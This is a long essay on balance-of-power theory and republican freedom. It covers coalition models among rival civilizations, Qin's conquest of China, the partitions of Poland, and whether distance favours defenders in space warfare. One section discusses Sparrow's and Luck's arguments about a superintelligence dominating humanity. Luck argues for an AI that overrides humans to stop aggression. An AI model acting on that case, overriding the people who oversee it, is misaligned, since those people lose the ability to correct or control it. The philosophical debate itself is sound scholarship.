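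The transfer does give C some protection that a republican could value. Before it, A and B could both have gained by attacking C, so C was safe only as long as they chose not to. Afterwards, B has a strong reason to refuse to join an attack, whatever it feels about C, because B might not survive if A grew any further. Wagner found that conflict of interest, like that between A and B here, promotes stability in such systems, and that in one sense the most stable number of members is three. Waltz, by contrast, expected two of the three to gang up on the other.

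However, this protection depends on exact numbers. If A's economy grew by a single unit while the others stayed the same size, A could defeat B and C together. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) reaches a similar result without assuming that anyone enforces agreements, but it compares the world in which the result holds to the "frictionless planes" of introductory physics. Countries in that world want only an infinitely divisible resource, which also measures their strength.

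Civilizations with rival values would not fit this description well. If B had to cede 30 units of untouched planets to A, it would lose more than strength, because A would fill the planets with people and B could never return them to their original state. Some values might rule out ceding anything. C's religion might forbid it to hand believers over to unbelievers, and C would then have to fight a war it could not win. But B might doubt that A would respect the 30–50 split once C was gone. B would then do better to stay out of the attack, and C could keep all 80 units.

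The model also leaves out any advantage for defenders, and adding one does not always help the weak. Suppose that attackers need more than twice the defenders' strength. A and B can still defeat C, since they have 220 units and need more than 160. But A and C can no longer defeat B, and B and C can no longer defeat A. C is now the only possible victim, and it has no winning coalition to offer anyone. A and B also have less to fear from each other. If they took 40 units each, they would have 160 and 140, and neither could conquer the other. A defensive advantage could therefore leave C worse off than it would be without one, unless the advantage is large enough for C to hold off both A and B.

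### A member nobody needs

A fourth civilization, D, might be unable to secure its survival. Suppose A has 120 units, B has 100, C has 70 and D has 10. Any two of the larger three can win without D, and D cannot turn any losing side into a winning one. D also can't save itself by giving A the 30 units it needs to reach 150, half the total, because D has only 10. The other three could divide D among themselves, as Poland's neighbours divided Poland in the eighteenth century, without any of them reaching 150.

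D's safety depends less on its own strength than on how strength is divided among the others. If A has 140 units, B has 100 and C has 50, then B and C together have exactly 150 and need D's 10 to defeat A, even though D is no stronger than before.

| Units held | Minimal winning coalitions | Not essential |
|---|---|---|
| A 120, B 100, C 80 | A+B, A+C, B+C | Nobody |
| A 150, B 100, C 50 | A+B, A+C | Nobody |
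| A 140, B 100, C 50, D 10 | A+B, A+C, B+C+D | Nobody |
| A 120, B 100, C 70, D 10 | A+B, A+C, B+C | D |

The last two rows differ only in that 20 units have moved from A to C. A might have ceded them in a settlement unrelated to D. After the transfer, no other civilization needs D, even though most people would expect a small civilization to be safer when the strongest one loses power to a weaker one.

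### Simpson's three masters

An essential member can still be at the mercy of a coalition. Simpson argues that this is true of everyone who lives among other people, and that freedom as Pettit defines it is therefore impossible.

Simpson's argument concerns citizens and their government. In Pettit's theory, the state protects citizens from one another, and the people protect each citizen from the state by being ready to resist it through votes, protests, civil disobedience and, in the last resort, revolution. But a people strong enough to overthrow a government is also strong enough to crush any one of its members. So each citizen is dominated by the state if the people lack this strength, and by the other citizens if they have it.

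Simpson supports the argument with a variation on the kindly master example. Three masters live with one slave. No master can interfere with him alone, but any two together can. One master wants to interfere and the other two refuse to help. Simpson thinks the two who refuse plainly dominate the slave, since he would lose his independence if either changed her mind. The hostile master does not dominate him, because nothing she could do alone would make any difference.

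Simpson's reasoning is uncomfortable for anyone who sees a balance of power as protection. Suppose A wants to divide C's planets but cannot take them alone, so it asks B to join in. If B refuses, the reasoning implies that B is the one that dominates C.

In a second version of the case, all three masters are kind and none wants to interfere. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because it still makes sense for him to ingratiate himself with them. He illustrates this with a Dalit, someone at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. The man is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker. But if an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to join in an attack, the other bystanders have the man at their mercy. If all the villagers sincerely rejected caste, he would be much safer, but only because their convictions had changed,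 and republicans deny that goodwill alone can make anyone free.

Simpson argues that groups can have abilities that none of their members has, so the villagers together may dominate the man at the well even though no single villager could successfully attack him. Holidaymakers can form a human chain to rescue a swimmer whom none of them could reach alone, and three officials may have to turn their keys at the same moment to launch a nuclear strike. Pettit's account also relies on such abilities, because nobody can carry out a revolution alone. Simpson's test is to imagine that every member of a group decides to interfere together, while everyone else's intentions stay the same. If they would succeed, they already have the ability. A and B pass this test, since C's 80 units could not stop their 220.

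### When is a possible coalition a real one?

Pettit can resist this conclusion because, as Simpson reports, he holds that a powerful group that does not yet exist poses only potential domination, and reduces people's freedom only to the extent that it is likely to form. Simpson replies that acting together takes much less than founding an organisation, since if one master is already willing, only one more has to change her mind.

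In their 2019 reply to Simpson, Lovett and Pettit argue that people who might one day combine are not yet an agent of the kind their definition of unfreedom requires, and that the eyeball test does not demand safety against every imaginable combination.

Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett, in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (2019), argue that someone thinking of joining an uprising or a mob has to expect enough others to join too. A written constitution can lead citizens to expect one another to resist a president who cancels an election, but they may have no such expectation about attacking a particular neighbour. They could then control their government without dominating each other.

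These replies are fairly convincing for a country of millions, where a conspiracy against one citizen would have to find recruits, keep its plans secret and overcome the police. They are much weaker for three civilizations. A and B are already organised agents with their own fleets, and they need to recruit only each other, which might take only one message. Their AI systems could work out how to divide C's planets faster than human diplomats could arrange a meeting. The distinction between possible and real coalitions gives C little reassurance if a coalition that could form this easily counts as merely possible.

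A and B might still hold back because they distrust what would happen after they won. This distrust is a stronger obstacle when the distribution is 150, 100 and 50 than when it is 120, 100 and 80. In the first case, A and B are more than strong enough to destroy C, but A can't offer B a deal that lets both gain and leaves B safe. In the second case, A can offer such a deal. A republican who accepts Ingham and Lovett's approach could therefore say that the coalition has a real ability to interfere in the second case and hardly any in the first.

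The obstacle would shrink if A and B could make binding promises to each other, because B could then accept A's growth in return for a guarantee. Binding promises could also help all three keep the peace, so better ways of making agreements would help both those who want to protect a civilization and those who conspire against it.

Simpson's argument applies to shared institutions as well as to a balance of power. If it succeeds, C would also be unfree under a court whose fleet any two members could command by outvoting the third. Simpson concludes that republicans should stop requiring an external check on everyone who could interfere. He thinks freedom depends partly on civic virtue, including people's willingness to restrain themselves when they could gain by attacking someone. C's freedom would then depend partly on B refusing to join an attack even when the spoils are good and A can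 be trusted. B could show this restraint and still want every planet left empty, but its values don't guarantee that restraint.

Simpson considers one way out, a safeguard that does not work through anyone's will and so could protect people without making them depend on anyone's permission. He doubts that social norms could do this, because disapproval alone won't stop a determined thief or murderer, and people have to decide to impose anything harsher. He adds, "Perhaps machines may become sources of unintentional protection. People are not." Between A, B and C, such a machine might be an automatic fleet that fired on whoever crossed a border first. But anyone able to reprogram it would be a new master, and a machine intelligent enough to resist all reprogramming might have a will of its own.

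### Friendly superintelligence as a master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023), a philosopher at Monash University, applies Pettit's theory to a protector of this kind, a superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare. Many researchers have tried to work out how to make such an AI, but Sparrow argues that success would not make people free, because the AI would be another kindly master. Humans would have good reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had also compared people to pets in 1970, when he remarked that if computers ever got control, lucky people might become their pets.

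It would not be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted and do it. Sparrow thinks a government leaves its citizens free only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that it must justify its decisions to them and they must be able to stop it if they remain unconvinced. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it, but a superintelligence could presumably defeat any such attempt.

Some researchers hope to build an AI that would never want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but thinks people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and wonders whether an AI with that limit would still be an agent. A permanent limit would also be dangerous if the AI's fixed idea of human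 interests were wrong. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

His argument would also apply if D turned to A for protection. A might defend D faithfully against B and C, but D could not remove A if their relationship soured.

Sparrow's standard raises Simpson's problem again, however. If humans together were strong enough to overthrow an AI, they would also be strong enough to do as they liked with any one person. Sparrow could answer that the second danger is much smaller, because people can find allies against a mob, while nobody could help them against a superintelligence.

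Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this would always be bad. He points out that Sparrow's reasons apply equally to a perfectly good God. Humans can't control God, overthrow God or meet God as an equal, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that God does not exist. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has to reject a premise, and Luck rejects the premise that people should want as much freedom as possible. He thinks they should want "optimal" freedom, which leaves room for someone who would interfere only when it was right to do so.

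Luck compares two futures. In both, an AI helps humans create technologies that corrupt them, and the humans decide to attack every alien civilization that has or is close to having superintelligent AI. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans go on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates humanity. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children because removing it would make good care and intimacy impossible.

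Luck is surely right that the second future is better, but the example shows only that something should be able to stop an aggressor. A court answerable to those it restrained could do this, and so could the aliens themselves if they had an AI as capable as humanity's. Luck's idea also depends on agreement about when interference is right, which A, B and C would not reach. A guardian that A considered perfectly good would create happy minds on the planets B keeps empty, and B would see it as an unusually strong version of A. Luck leaves open whether a friendly AI would be the kind of agent that can dominate anyone.

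### Would a second superintelligence free humans?

Sparrow and Luck both discuss a single superintelligence, but there might be two, X and Y, and each might keep the other from mistreating people. If Y would defend humans against X only because it is kind, humans have exchanged one kindly master for another. X can harm them whenever Y stands aside, and they cannot control whether Y does.

Y might instead defend humans because X would grow dangerously strong by absorbing them. Humans would then be in a position like C's after paying tribute. This is better than relying on Y's kindness, because Y's motive would survive a change in its feelings about people. But Y would be acting to protect itself, and it would have no reason to keep defending humans if X found another way to grow or Y no longer feared X.

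Humans would be better placed if they could decide which of the two superintelligences, X or Y, prevailed. In the model of Niou and colleagues, even a very weak party can do this. Suppose that X and Y have 149 units each and humans have 2. Humans are essential because whichever side they join has 151 of the 300 units. If X led Y by more than 2 units, it would have over half of the total and could ignore humans. Humans would also be dispensable if there were a third superintelligence and the units were divided 100, 99, 99 and 2, because any two superintelligences could win without them. Humans would therefore have more influence between two equal rivals than among three.

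These figures assume that human help is worth something to a superintelligence. If people could add nothing to either side, they would be in D's position no matter how many superintelligences there were. People might still matter if they controlled something that X and Y needed and could not seize, such as a code that unlocks a power station.

If X would help the humans remove Y, and Y would help them remove X, the humans would have the check on each that Sparrow thinks they would lack against a single superintelligence. They would have no such check on X and Y together. The two could agree to divide the humans' 2 units equally, which would give each exactly 150. The humans' best reply would be to cede one unit to X and keep the other.

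## How long past balances lasted and whom they sacrificed

A deal between X and Y at the humans' expense would leave the balance between X and Y intact. States have often made such deals, and their history also gives some idea of how long a balance can last.

Most theories of the balance of power are based on European history since about 1500, a period in which no state conquered all the others. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of other state systems, two of them about Rome, to test whether Europe was typical.

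| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated the region, then collapsed |
| India | c. 600–232 BC | One kingdom built an empire over most of the subcontinent |
| China | 656–221 BC | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BC | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Mediterranean | From c. 201 BC | Rome came to dominate the whole sea |
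| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China ranked above its neighbours for most of the period |
| Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, which Spain conquered |

Kaufman and his co-editors call a system balanced if it has two or more leading powers of roughly equal strength. One state has hegemony over another if it effectively controls the other's foreign policy, and a system is mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. By this standard, Rome dominated its system even though it never controlled the Parthians to the east. An alliance counts as balancing only if it aims to stop a state that might dominate everyone, so helping the strongest power against a local enemy is the opposite of balancing.

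Waltz expected balances to keep forming, but in these cases, Kaufman and colleagues report, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They suggest this happens because each state would rather leave resistance to others, may be unsure which rival is the most dangerous, and may help a distant power against a weaker neighbor. The eight studies are not a random sample, and some of these systems are famous because an empire conquered them, so the studies show that balances do not always return, but not how likely a new balance would be to fail.

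### How Qin conquered its rivals

For three centuries, ancient China would have been good evidence for Waltz. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui dates its state system from 656 BC, when Qi led an alliance against Chu, a powerful state in the south. Jin stopped Chu again in 632 BC. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC but then expanded too far, and its neighbour Yue conquered it. Wei and Qi later tried to dominate the other states, which defeated them both.

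Qin, in the far west, had mostly defended itself. From 356 BC its rulers removed the nobility from the administration, extended their control down to individual households, gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything above subsistence and introduced universal conscription. Before these reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51.

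Other states allied against Qin in only eight of its 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the three that defeated it did not stop it for long. Its six main rivals also attacked one another, and for decades Qi looked more dangerous than Qin. Qin exploited this. In 312 BC it offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory to abandon his alliance with Qi, but handed over only six after he did. In 247 BC, after an allied army under a general from Wei had beaten Qin, Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

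By about 257 BC Qin held roughly half the territory in the system, and the other six states could no longer match it even together. Han and Wei ceded land to Qin without fighting. C's tribute saves it in the model of Niou and colleagues, but ceding land did not save Han and Wei, because the other states did not stop Qin in time. By 236 BC Han and Wei had each shrunk to the size of a single prefecture. Qin annexed all six rivals between 230 and 221 BC.

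### Why nobody conquered Europe

Hui compares China with Europe between 1495 and 1815. Chinese states had kept one another in check for almost as long before Qin's reforms. She attributes Europe's different outcome only partly to alliances. For most of this time the would-be conquerors were badly organised. The kings of France and the Habsburgs, who ruled Spain and Austria, relied on mercenaries, borrowed against future taxes and sold public offices. They were often close to bankruptcy, their unpaid soldiers mutinied, and they could rarely hold what they took. They also needed defeated states as allies, so they did not slaughter captured armies, whereas Qin had done so to keep its rivals from recovering.

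France came close to conquering Europe after the Revolution, when it introduced its own conscription and direct rule. But Napoleon still depended on allies, who supplied half of his 600,000 troops when he invaded Russia in 1812, and Britain had the money to lure such allies away. Qin had raised an army of the same size against Chu from its own population, although France may have had more people than all the Chinese states combined.

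Rosecrance and Lo argue in *Balancing, Stability, and War* (1996) that other states did not balance against Napoleon until 1813. Hui disagrees, because Britain was determined to stop him, if only for its own sake. But if she is right about the mercenaries and the debts, Europe's states survived partly because their most ambitious neighbours could not pay their soldiers. A civilization with superintelligent administrators would probably not have that weakness.

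### Land powers, sea powers and groups of three

States seem readier to unite against a leading land power than a leading sea power. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) studied the last five centuries and found that states often formed alliances against the leading power within Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power in the wider world. Alliances against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller as power at sea became more concentrated, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking land from other great powers. They are therefore not puzzled that no alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War.

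A wants planets so that it can fill them with happy minds. This makes it resemble the land powers, so B and C should be quick to unite against it. They might be slower to oppose a civilization that wanted only to trade, and by the time it alarmed them, it could have the economic leverage that worries Wood.

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three systems that, like that of A, B and C, had exactly three leading powers: the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and China again in the sixth. It finds such systems more warlike than those with two leading powers or with more than three. The two weaker powers usually join forces against the strongest, but if one of the three suddenly declines, the other two rush to exploit its weakness. This finding and Wagner's result that three is in one sense the most stable number could both be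 right, because his result concerned survival, not peace. Even so, two of the Three Kingdoms were conquered within about sixty years.

It is also unclear whether equal power makes war less likely. Powell (1996) called the statistical evidence equivocal in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*. One study he cites found that an even distribution of power was more stable, while two others found that having one side much stronger was safer.

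Only a modest version of balance-of-power theory therefore survives. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), separates the theory from explanations of why power is sometimes evenly spread and of why states act against a strong rival. Either kind of explanation can be true even if systems have no natural tendency towards balance. In his summary for Duck of Minerva, he allows that a weak version of the theory might be saved by keeping the pressures Waltz described and dropping his predictions about where they lead. But he notes that nearly all realists accept those pressures, including those who expect one state to lead the rest. The weak version gives B reason to expect that A and C will watch each other's strength closely, but no reason to expect the balance to recover if A upsets it.

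### The partitions of Poland

A balance can also last while destroying a country that is not one of its main members. In the early 1770s Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, which alarmed Austria. Frederick the Great of Prussia wanted to keep Austria from going to war, so he arranged for all three powers to take land from Poland-Lithuania instead in 1772. Further partitions in 1793 and 1795 took the rest of the country.

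| Land taken (thousand km²) | Russia | Prussia | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1772 | 92 | 36 | 83 |
| 1793 | 250 | 58 | 0 |
| 1795 | 120 | 55 | 47 |

The three powers accepted unequal areas as long as none of them felt left behind. In 1772 Russia took the most land, but Austria gained about twice as many people.

The weak civilization D could meet the same end. If A, B and C divided its 10 units in proportion to their own 120, 100 and 70, they would have about 124, 103 and 72. Their relative strength would not change, so the balance would be as good as before even though D would no longer exist.

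On Pettit's account, Poland was unfree well before it lost any land, because its neighbours could interfere in its affairs with little risk to themselves. Russia did so repeatedly. After the first partition it made itself the guarantor of new Polish laws, which gave it an excuse to intervene if the Poles changed them. In 1791 the Poles adopted a constitution that ended each deputy's power to veto legislation and was meant to strengthen the state. Russia invaded the next year with the support of Polish nobles who opposed the reform. In 1793 Russia and Prussia took more than half of the remaining territory and made the Polish parliament approve the loss. They crushed a national uprising that began in 1794, then divided what was left with Austria. Poland did not regain its independence until 1918.

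Poland had therefore tried to gain the means to defend itself, as reciprocal power requires, and the attempt provoked an attack. The same might happen to D if its neighbours noticed it building forts and could strike before it finished.

Perhaps Poland could have joined the great powers if its own constitution had not kept it weak for a century, as a supporter of the balance could argue, but most small states never had that chance. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Some had joined larger states through marriage or agreement, but many had not. People outside Europe often fared worse. Hui notes that Europeans used brutal methods against colonial populations that they rarely used on one another, and suggests that the colonies served as an outlet for this brutality. The "liberties of Europe" that statesmen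 claimed to protect were mainly those of the stronger European states.

### The peace since 1945

Even the stronger states paid heavily for their independence. According to *The Past and Future of War*, the great powers were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Since 1945 they have hardly fought one another directly. (American and Chinese troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so the exact length of the peace depends on whether China was already a great power.)

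Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation. No conquest is worth the loss of one's own cities, and a leader with nuclear-armed enemies can foresee that loss much more clearly than the leaders of 1914 foresaw theirs. But the same decades also brought more trade, American predominance and vivid memories of two world wars, and historians can't test what would have happened without nuclear weapons.

Luck may have helped too. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped small warning charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Deterrence gave both governments a reason not to start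 a nuclear war on purpose, but it could not prevent a mistake.

Scholars also dispute whether the peace has lasted long enough to show that anything has changed. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), treats it as part of a real decline in violence. Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), modelled wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

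It is hard to settle whether 80 years without a great-power war reflects a real change, because estimates of how often such wars used to break out depend on which past wars one counts. If they broke out at random about once every 25 years, the chance of 80 years without one would be about 4%, and it would be reasonable to suspect a real change. If they broke out about once every 40 years, the chance would be about 14%, which is not very surprising.

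The superpowers kept the peace with each other but armed opposite sides in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. When the Soviet army crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the United States stayed out, partly because it feared a wider war.

### Rulers who never die

Some of this history should apply to A, B and C, because it doesn't depend on having a human body or lifespan. Any power can be tempted to leave the fighting to others, misjudge which rival is most dangerous, or settle a quarrel at the expense of a party nobody needs.

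How often and how quickly balances failed is a much poorer guide, because rulers' deaths decided some of the contests. Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762, when Prussia was close to defeat, and her successor, who admired Frederick, made peace with him. Qin's empire collapsed within a few years of its first emperor's death. If AI systems that never aged ruled A, B and C, a civilization near defeat could not be rescued this way, and a conqueror's empire would not break up over who should inherit it. A patient ruler could also spend ten thousand years on the kind of gradual expansion that took Qin little more than a century. But defenders would benefit too, because a ruler that never died might avoid the kind of struggles for power at home that lost Qi its early lead in China.

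Copying minds would also help both sides. Qin killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers because its rivals could not quickly replace them. A civilization that could copy its minds might replace its losses as fast as it could build computers to run the copies, provided it still had the energy and materials. A conqueror could copy loyal administrators and send them to every world it took, which Europe's kings could never do.

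Distance would slow any response. Kaufman and his co-editors observe that rulers can control more territory when people and messages travel faster. If A were fifty light years across, sending a question from one end to the other and getting an answer would take at least a century, and A might split into several civilizations that no longer obeyed a common ruler. C might lose several worlds before B even heard of the attack. A, B and C may also have nobody beyond their borders who could help restore the balance, as Russia and the United States did after entering the European system from outside its core.

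## Would distance and advanced technology favour defenders?

If help might arrive centuries late, C has to be able to hold out alone. Deterrence by denial would bring C closer to non-domination than the threat of retaliation would, but whether C can achieve denial depends largely on how many more resources it takes to seize something in space than to hold it.

The advantage also has to be large. C needs more than 2.75 to one to be safe from A and B together, and a smaller advantage might leave C worse off than having no advantage.

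### Why more investment can help defenders

Advanced technology would let both sides build far more weapons and defences. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who benefits when attacker and defender increase their investments in the same proportion. In its models, as investment grows, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

Suppose C must guard ten planets and cannot tell which of them A will attack. At most one unit of troops can fight usefully at any planet, because troops in a larger force would obstruct one another, and each defending unit uses up two attacking units. If each side has two units, C can put only 0.2 units at each planet. A sends one unit to each of two planets, loses 0.4 units at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If each side has five units, C can put half a unit at every planet, which is enough to use up the one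 unit A can usefully send there. A gets nothing through, although the two sides still have equal forces.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first stage "gap exploitation", because the attacker can pick out thinly guarded places, and the second stage "defensive saturation", because no such places remain. But C reaches saturation only if its forces grow faster than the number of places it has to guard, so doubling both its troops and its planets would leave it no better protected.

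Their second model concerns cyber-attack, one of the hardest threats for a supporter of the balance to answer. Suppose C's software has ten flaws, and A and C each find some of them at random. A can exploit a flaw only if C has not found and fixed it. If A finds *a* flaws and C finds *d*, A can expect to exploit *a*(10 − *d*)/10 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws A can expect to exploit |
|---|---|
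| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

C is no safer when both sides find eight flaws than when both find two. Even when both find nine, A can expect to have about one flaw left to exploit, which might be enough to corrupt the AI that runs C. C therefore needs to find almost all its flaws, and find them faster than new software adds more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools could eventually make this possible, though such tools might help attackers first. A would have fewer flaws left to exploit than the table shows if both sides' tools tended to find the same ones.

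The pattern does not hold for every weapon. It requires, among other things, that a defender can nearly always stop an attack at a point it has fully covered, and that it has the resources to cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets their conditions but think defence against swarms of drones might.

### What a weak defence would cost

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two identical states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. As attacking gets easier, each has to spend more on arms to deter the other, and eventually they fight.

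In the model, states are worst off when attacking is neither very easy nor very hard. Deterrence is then expensive, and wars are long and destructive. When attackers have a very large advantage, striking first matters more than having a bigger army, so states arm less and wars end quickly.

For a republican, the second rise in welfare is not a gain in freedom. In this model, the loser of a war ceases to exist, and the winner takes everything and never has to arm again. Each state's welfare averages the outcomes of winning and losing, so an even chance of ruling everything or disappearing can score higher than a heavily armed peace. C would have little reason to welcome that gamble. The model also leaves out any third party that might help the weaker side.

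Bressler and colleagues also urge caution. Leaders have often overestimated how easy an attack would be, as Iraq's did when they invaded Iran in 1980 and began a war that lasted eight years. Bressler and colleagues also think it better for states to unite by agreement than by conquest, since a federation ends the harms of anarchy without a war.

### A war between two galaxies

In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to work out whether distance would give defenders the large advantage that Bressler and colleagues consider best. Millidge is not a physicist, and some of the figures need correcting. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the analysis to a wider audience in 2026.

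Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. A different civilization fills each galaxy and can use the energy of all its stars. Both have invented every useful technology that known physics allows, so neither can travel faster than light. An attacker's main weapons are then beams of light, very fast projectiles, and invasion fleets.

Lasers around a galaxy's stars could all fire at one spot, with a combined power of about 10³⁵ watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes a little over 10³² joules, so a well-focused beam would need about two milliseconds. (Millidge and Wiblin both say microseconds, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) The victim would have no warning, because nothing travels faster than light.

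Focusing the beam would be harder than Millidge suggests. Light spreads as it travels, and the smallest spot a laser can make has a radius of about

1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the laser.

Focusing infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre onto a spot 300 km in radius in the other galaxy would require an array of lasers nearly 100 million km wide. Millidge mentions thousands of kilometres. An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out this error but overstates the necessary width at least a thousandfold. Lasers orbiting a single star could span 100 million km if they kept their light waves exactly in step.

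An array 1,000 km wide would spread its beam over a spot about 29 million km in radius, but at full power the beam would still destroy the Earth within a day.

The attacker must aim the beam using old information. Light from the target takes 2.5 million years to reach the attacker, and the beam takes as long to return, so the attacker must predict where the target will be five million years after that light left it. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit. But a space habitat that changed its speed by only one kilometre per second could by then be about 17 light years from its predicted position. A beam wide enough to cover everywhere the habitat might be would be about a thousandth as bright as sunlight on Earth.

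Projectiles can correct their aim as they approach. At 0.9 of the speed of light, one would take about 2.78 million years to cross the gap, so a defender who saw the launch would have about 278,000 years' warning (Millidge and Wiblin give 250,000). The defender could deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. A sideways push of a third of a metre per second, a year before impact, would make it miss by 10,000 km unless it could steer back.

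The critique objects that a late push would take a lot of energy, estimating that deflecting a million-tonne projectile about an hour before impact would require some 10²⁰ joules. But the projectile would carry about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use only about a millionth of the energy the attacker had used.

Detection is a more serious problem. The projectiles could be cold and dark, and if the defender first spotted one a light hour away, it would strike less than seven minutes after its light reached the defender. A defender would need sensors and lasers far outside its own galaxy, and enough of them to handle vast numbers of projectiles at once.

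Invasion fleets are the weakest of the three because they have to slow down. A ship that brakes with rockets must point its exhaust at the defenders, for thousands of years by Millidge's estimate. Magnetic sails could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without using fuel, but according to the critique, they would glow. Any surviving ships would then face an entire civilization's industry, with their own supplies millions of light years away.

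Millidge concludes that an attacker would spend far more than it could gain. According to the critique, the reasoning has nine faults, but the conclusion is probably right. One objection in the critique is that Millidge assumes two equal sides, so the result might not protect a civilization from a rival with many times its resources.

### The same weapons at closer range

Most of the defender's advantage comes from distance, but civilizations that all began on one planet might be close neighbours. Millidge thinks defenders would have only a small advantage in a war between nearby stars. The warning times below assume that the defender sees the launch.

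| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when a beam arrives | Warning of a projectile at 0.9 of light speed | Warning at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light years | 8 years | 5 months | 15 days |
| 50,000 light years | 100,000 years | 5,600 years | 500 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

At four light years, a habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second could be at most about 250 million km from where the attacker expected it. The attacker could spread the output of a single star over that area and still light it more brightly than the Sun lights the Earth. If it added the output of other stars, it could burn the habitat without knowing where in that area the habitat was.

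Millidge gives no ratio for neighbouring stars, but a small advantage could easily fall short of what C needs against A and B together.

### What a defender has to give up

Even between galaxies, only defenders who have prepared have the advantage. Millidge's ideal defender takes its stars apart for their hydrogen and lives in billions of habitats, each with its own fuel and an unpredictable orbit. Attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog", in the phrase that Wiblin quotes. The critique points out that the habitats would still give off as much heat as before. That heat would show an attacker roughly where the civilization was, but it would be millions of years old, so it would not show where any habitat was now.

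Unlike Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender, which guards every point, Millidge's can survive losing any one of them. But a scattered computer uses energy less efficiently and thinks more slowly than a compact one, because signals take longer to cross it.

C could probably accept this, since believers can pray in a moving habitat. B could not, because it wants worlds left untouched, which rules out taking them apart or moving them. Its planets would stay on predictable orbits, where any beam could hit them. B might be able to stop A from settling them, since settlers have to slow down and land, but it could not stop A from burning them.

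A would gain little by burning them, except as a threat. Wiblin observes that even a machine that wanted only paperclips would end up with fewer if it invaded its neighbours, and A could reason the same way about happy minds. Both Millidge and Wiblin make an exception for an attacker that values destruction for its own sake, but rival values make that exception more likely than it sounds. B might prefer a dead planet to one that A had filled with people, and C might prefer no minds to unbelieving ones, so either could gain from a bombardment even if it won no territory.

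Young civilizations are in the most danger because they have not yet dispersed. Wiblin describes humanity as maximally vulnerable, since everyone lives on one planet whose orbit is predictable for billions of years. But he thinks an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely, because nobody has attacked in the past billion years.

Distance helps the defender here as well. If a civilization in Andromeda saw B starting to disperse and fired at once, its beam would arrive five million years after B had begun. A rival four light years away could hit B after eight years. B might then be attacked before it had dispersed enough to be safe, much as Russia invaded Poland in 1792 before Poland's reforms could strengthen it.

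### A permanent balance and a permanent division

Defenders have had the advantage before and lost it. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives the examples of castles and trench warfare, which attackers eventually learned to overcome. He thinks the advantage could last if defenders still had it at technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent. A balance of power could then last forever, because no new weapon would upset it.

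It would also make the first division of resources very hard to change. If A, B and C began with 120, 100 and 80 units, they could trade star systems or give them away, but none could take them by force. MacAskill points out that much would then depend on how people first divided the stars. If whoever arrived first could keep a system, the groups that were strongest at that moment would hold most of space indefinitely. An auction would similarly favour whoever was rich at the time.

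That moment could come early. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

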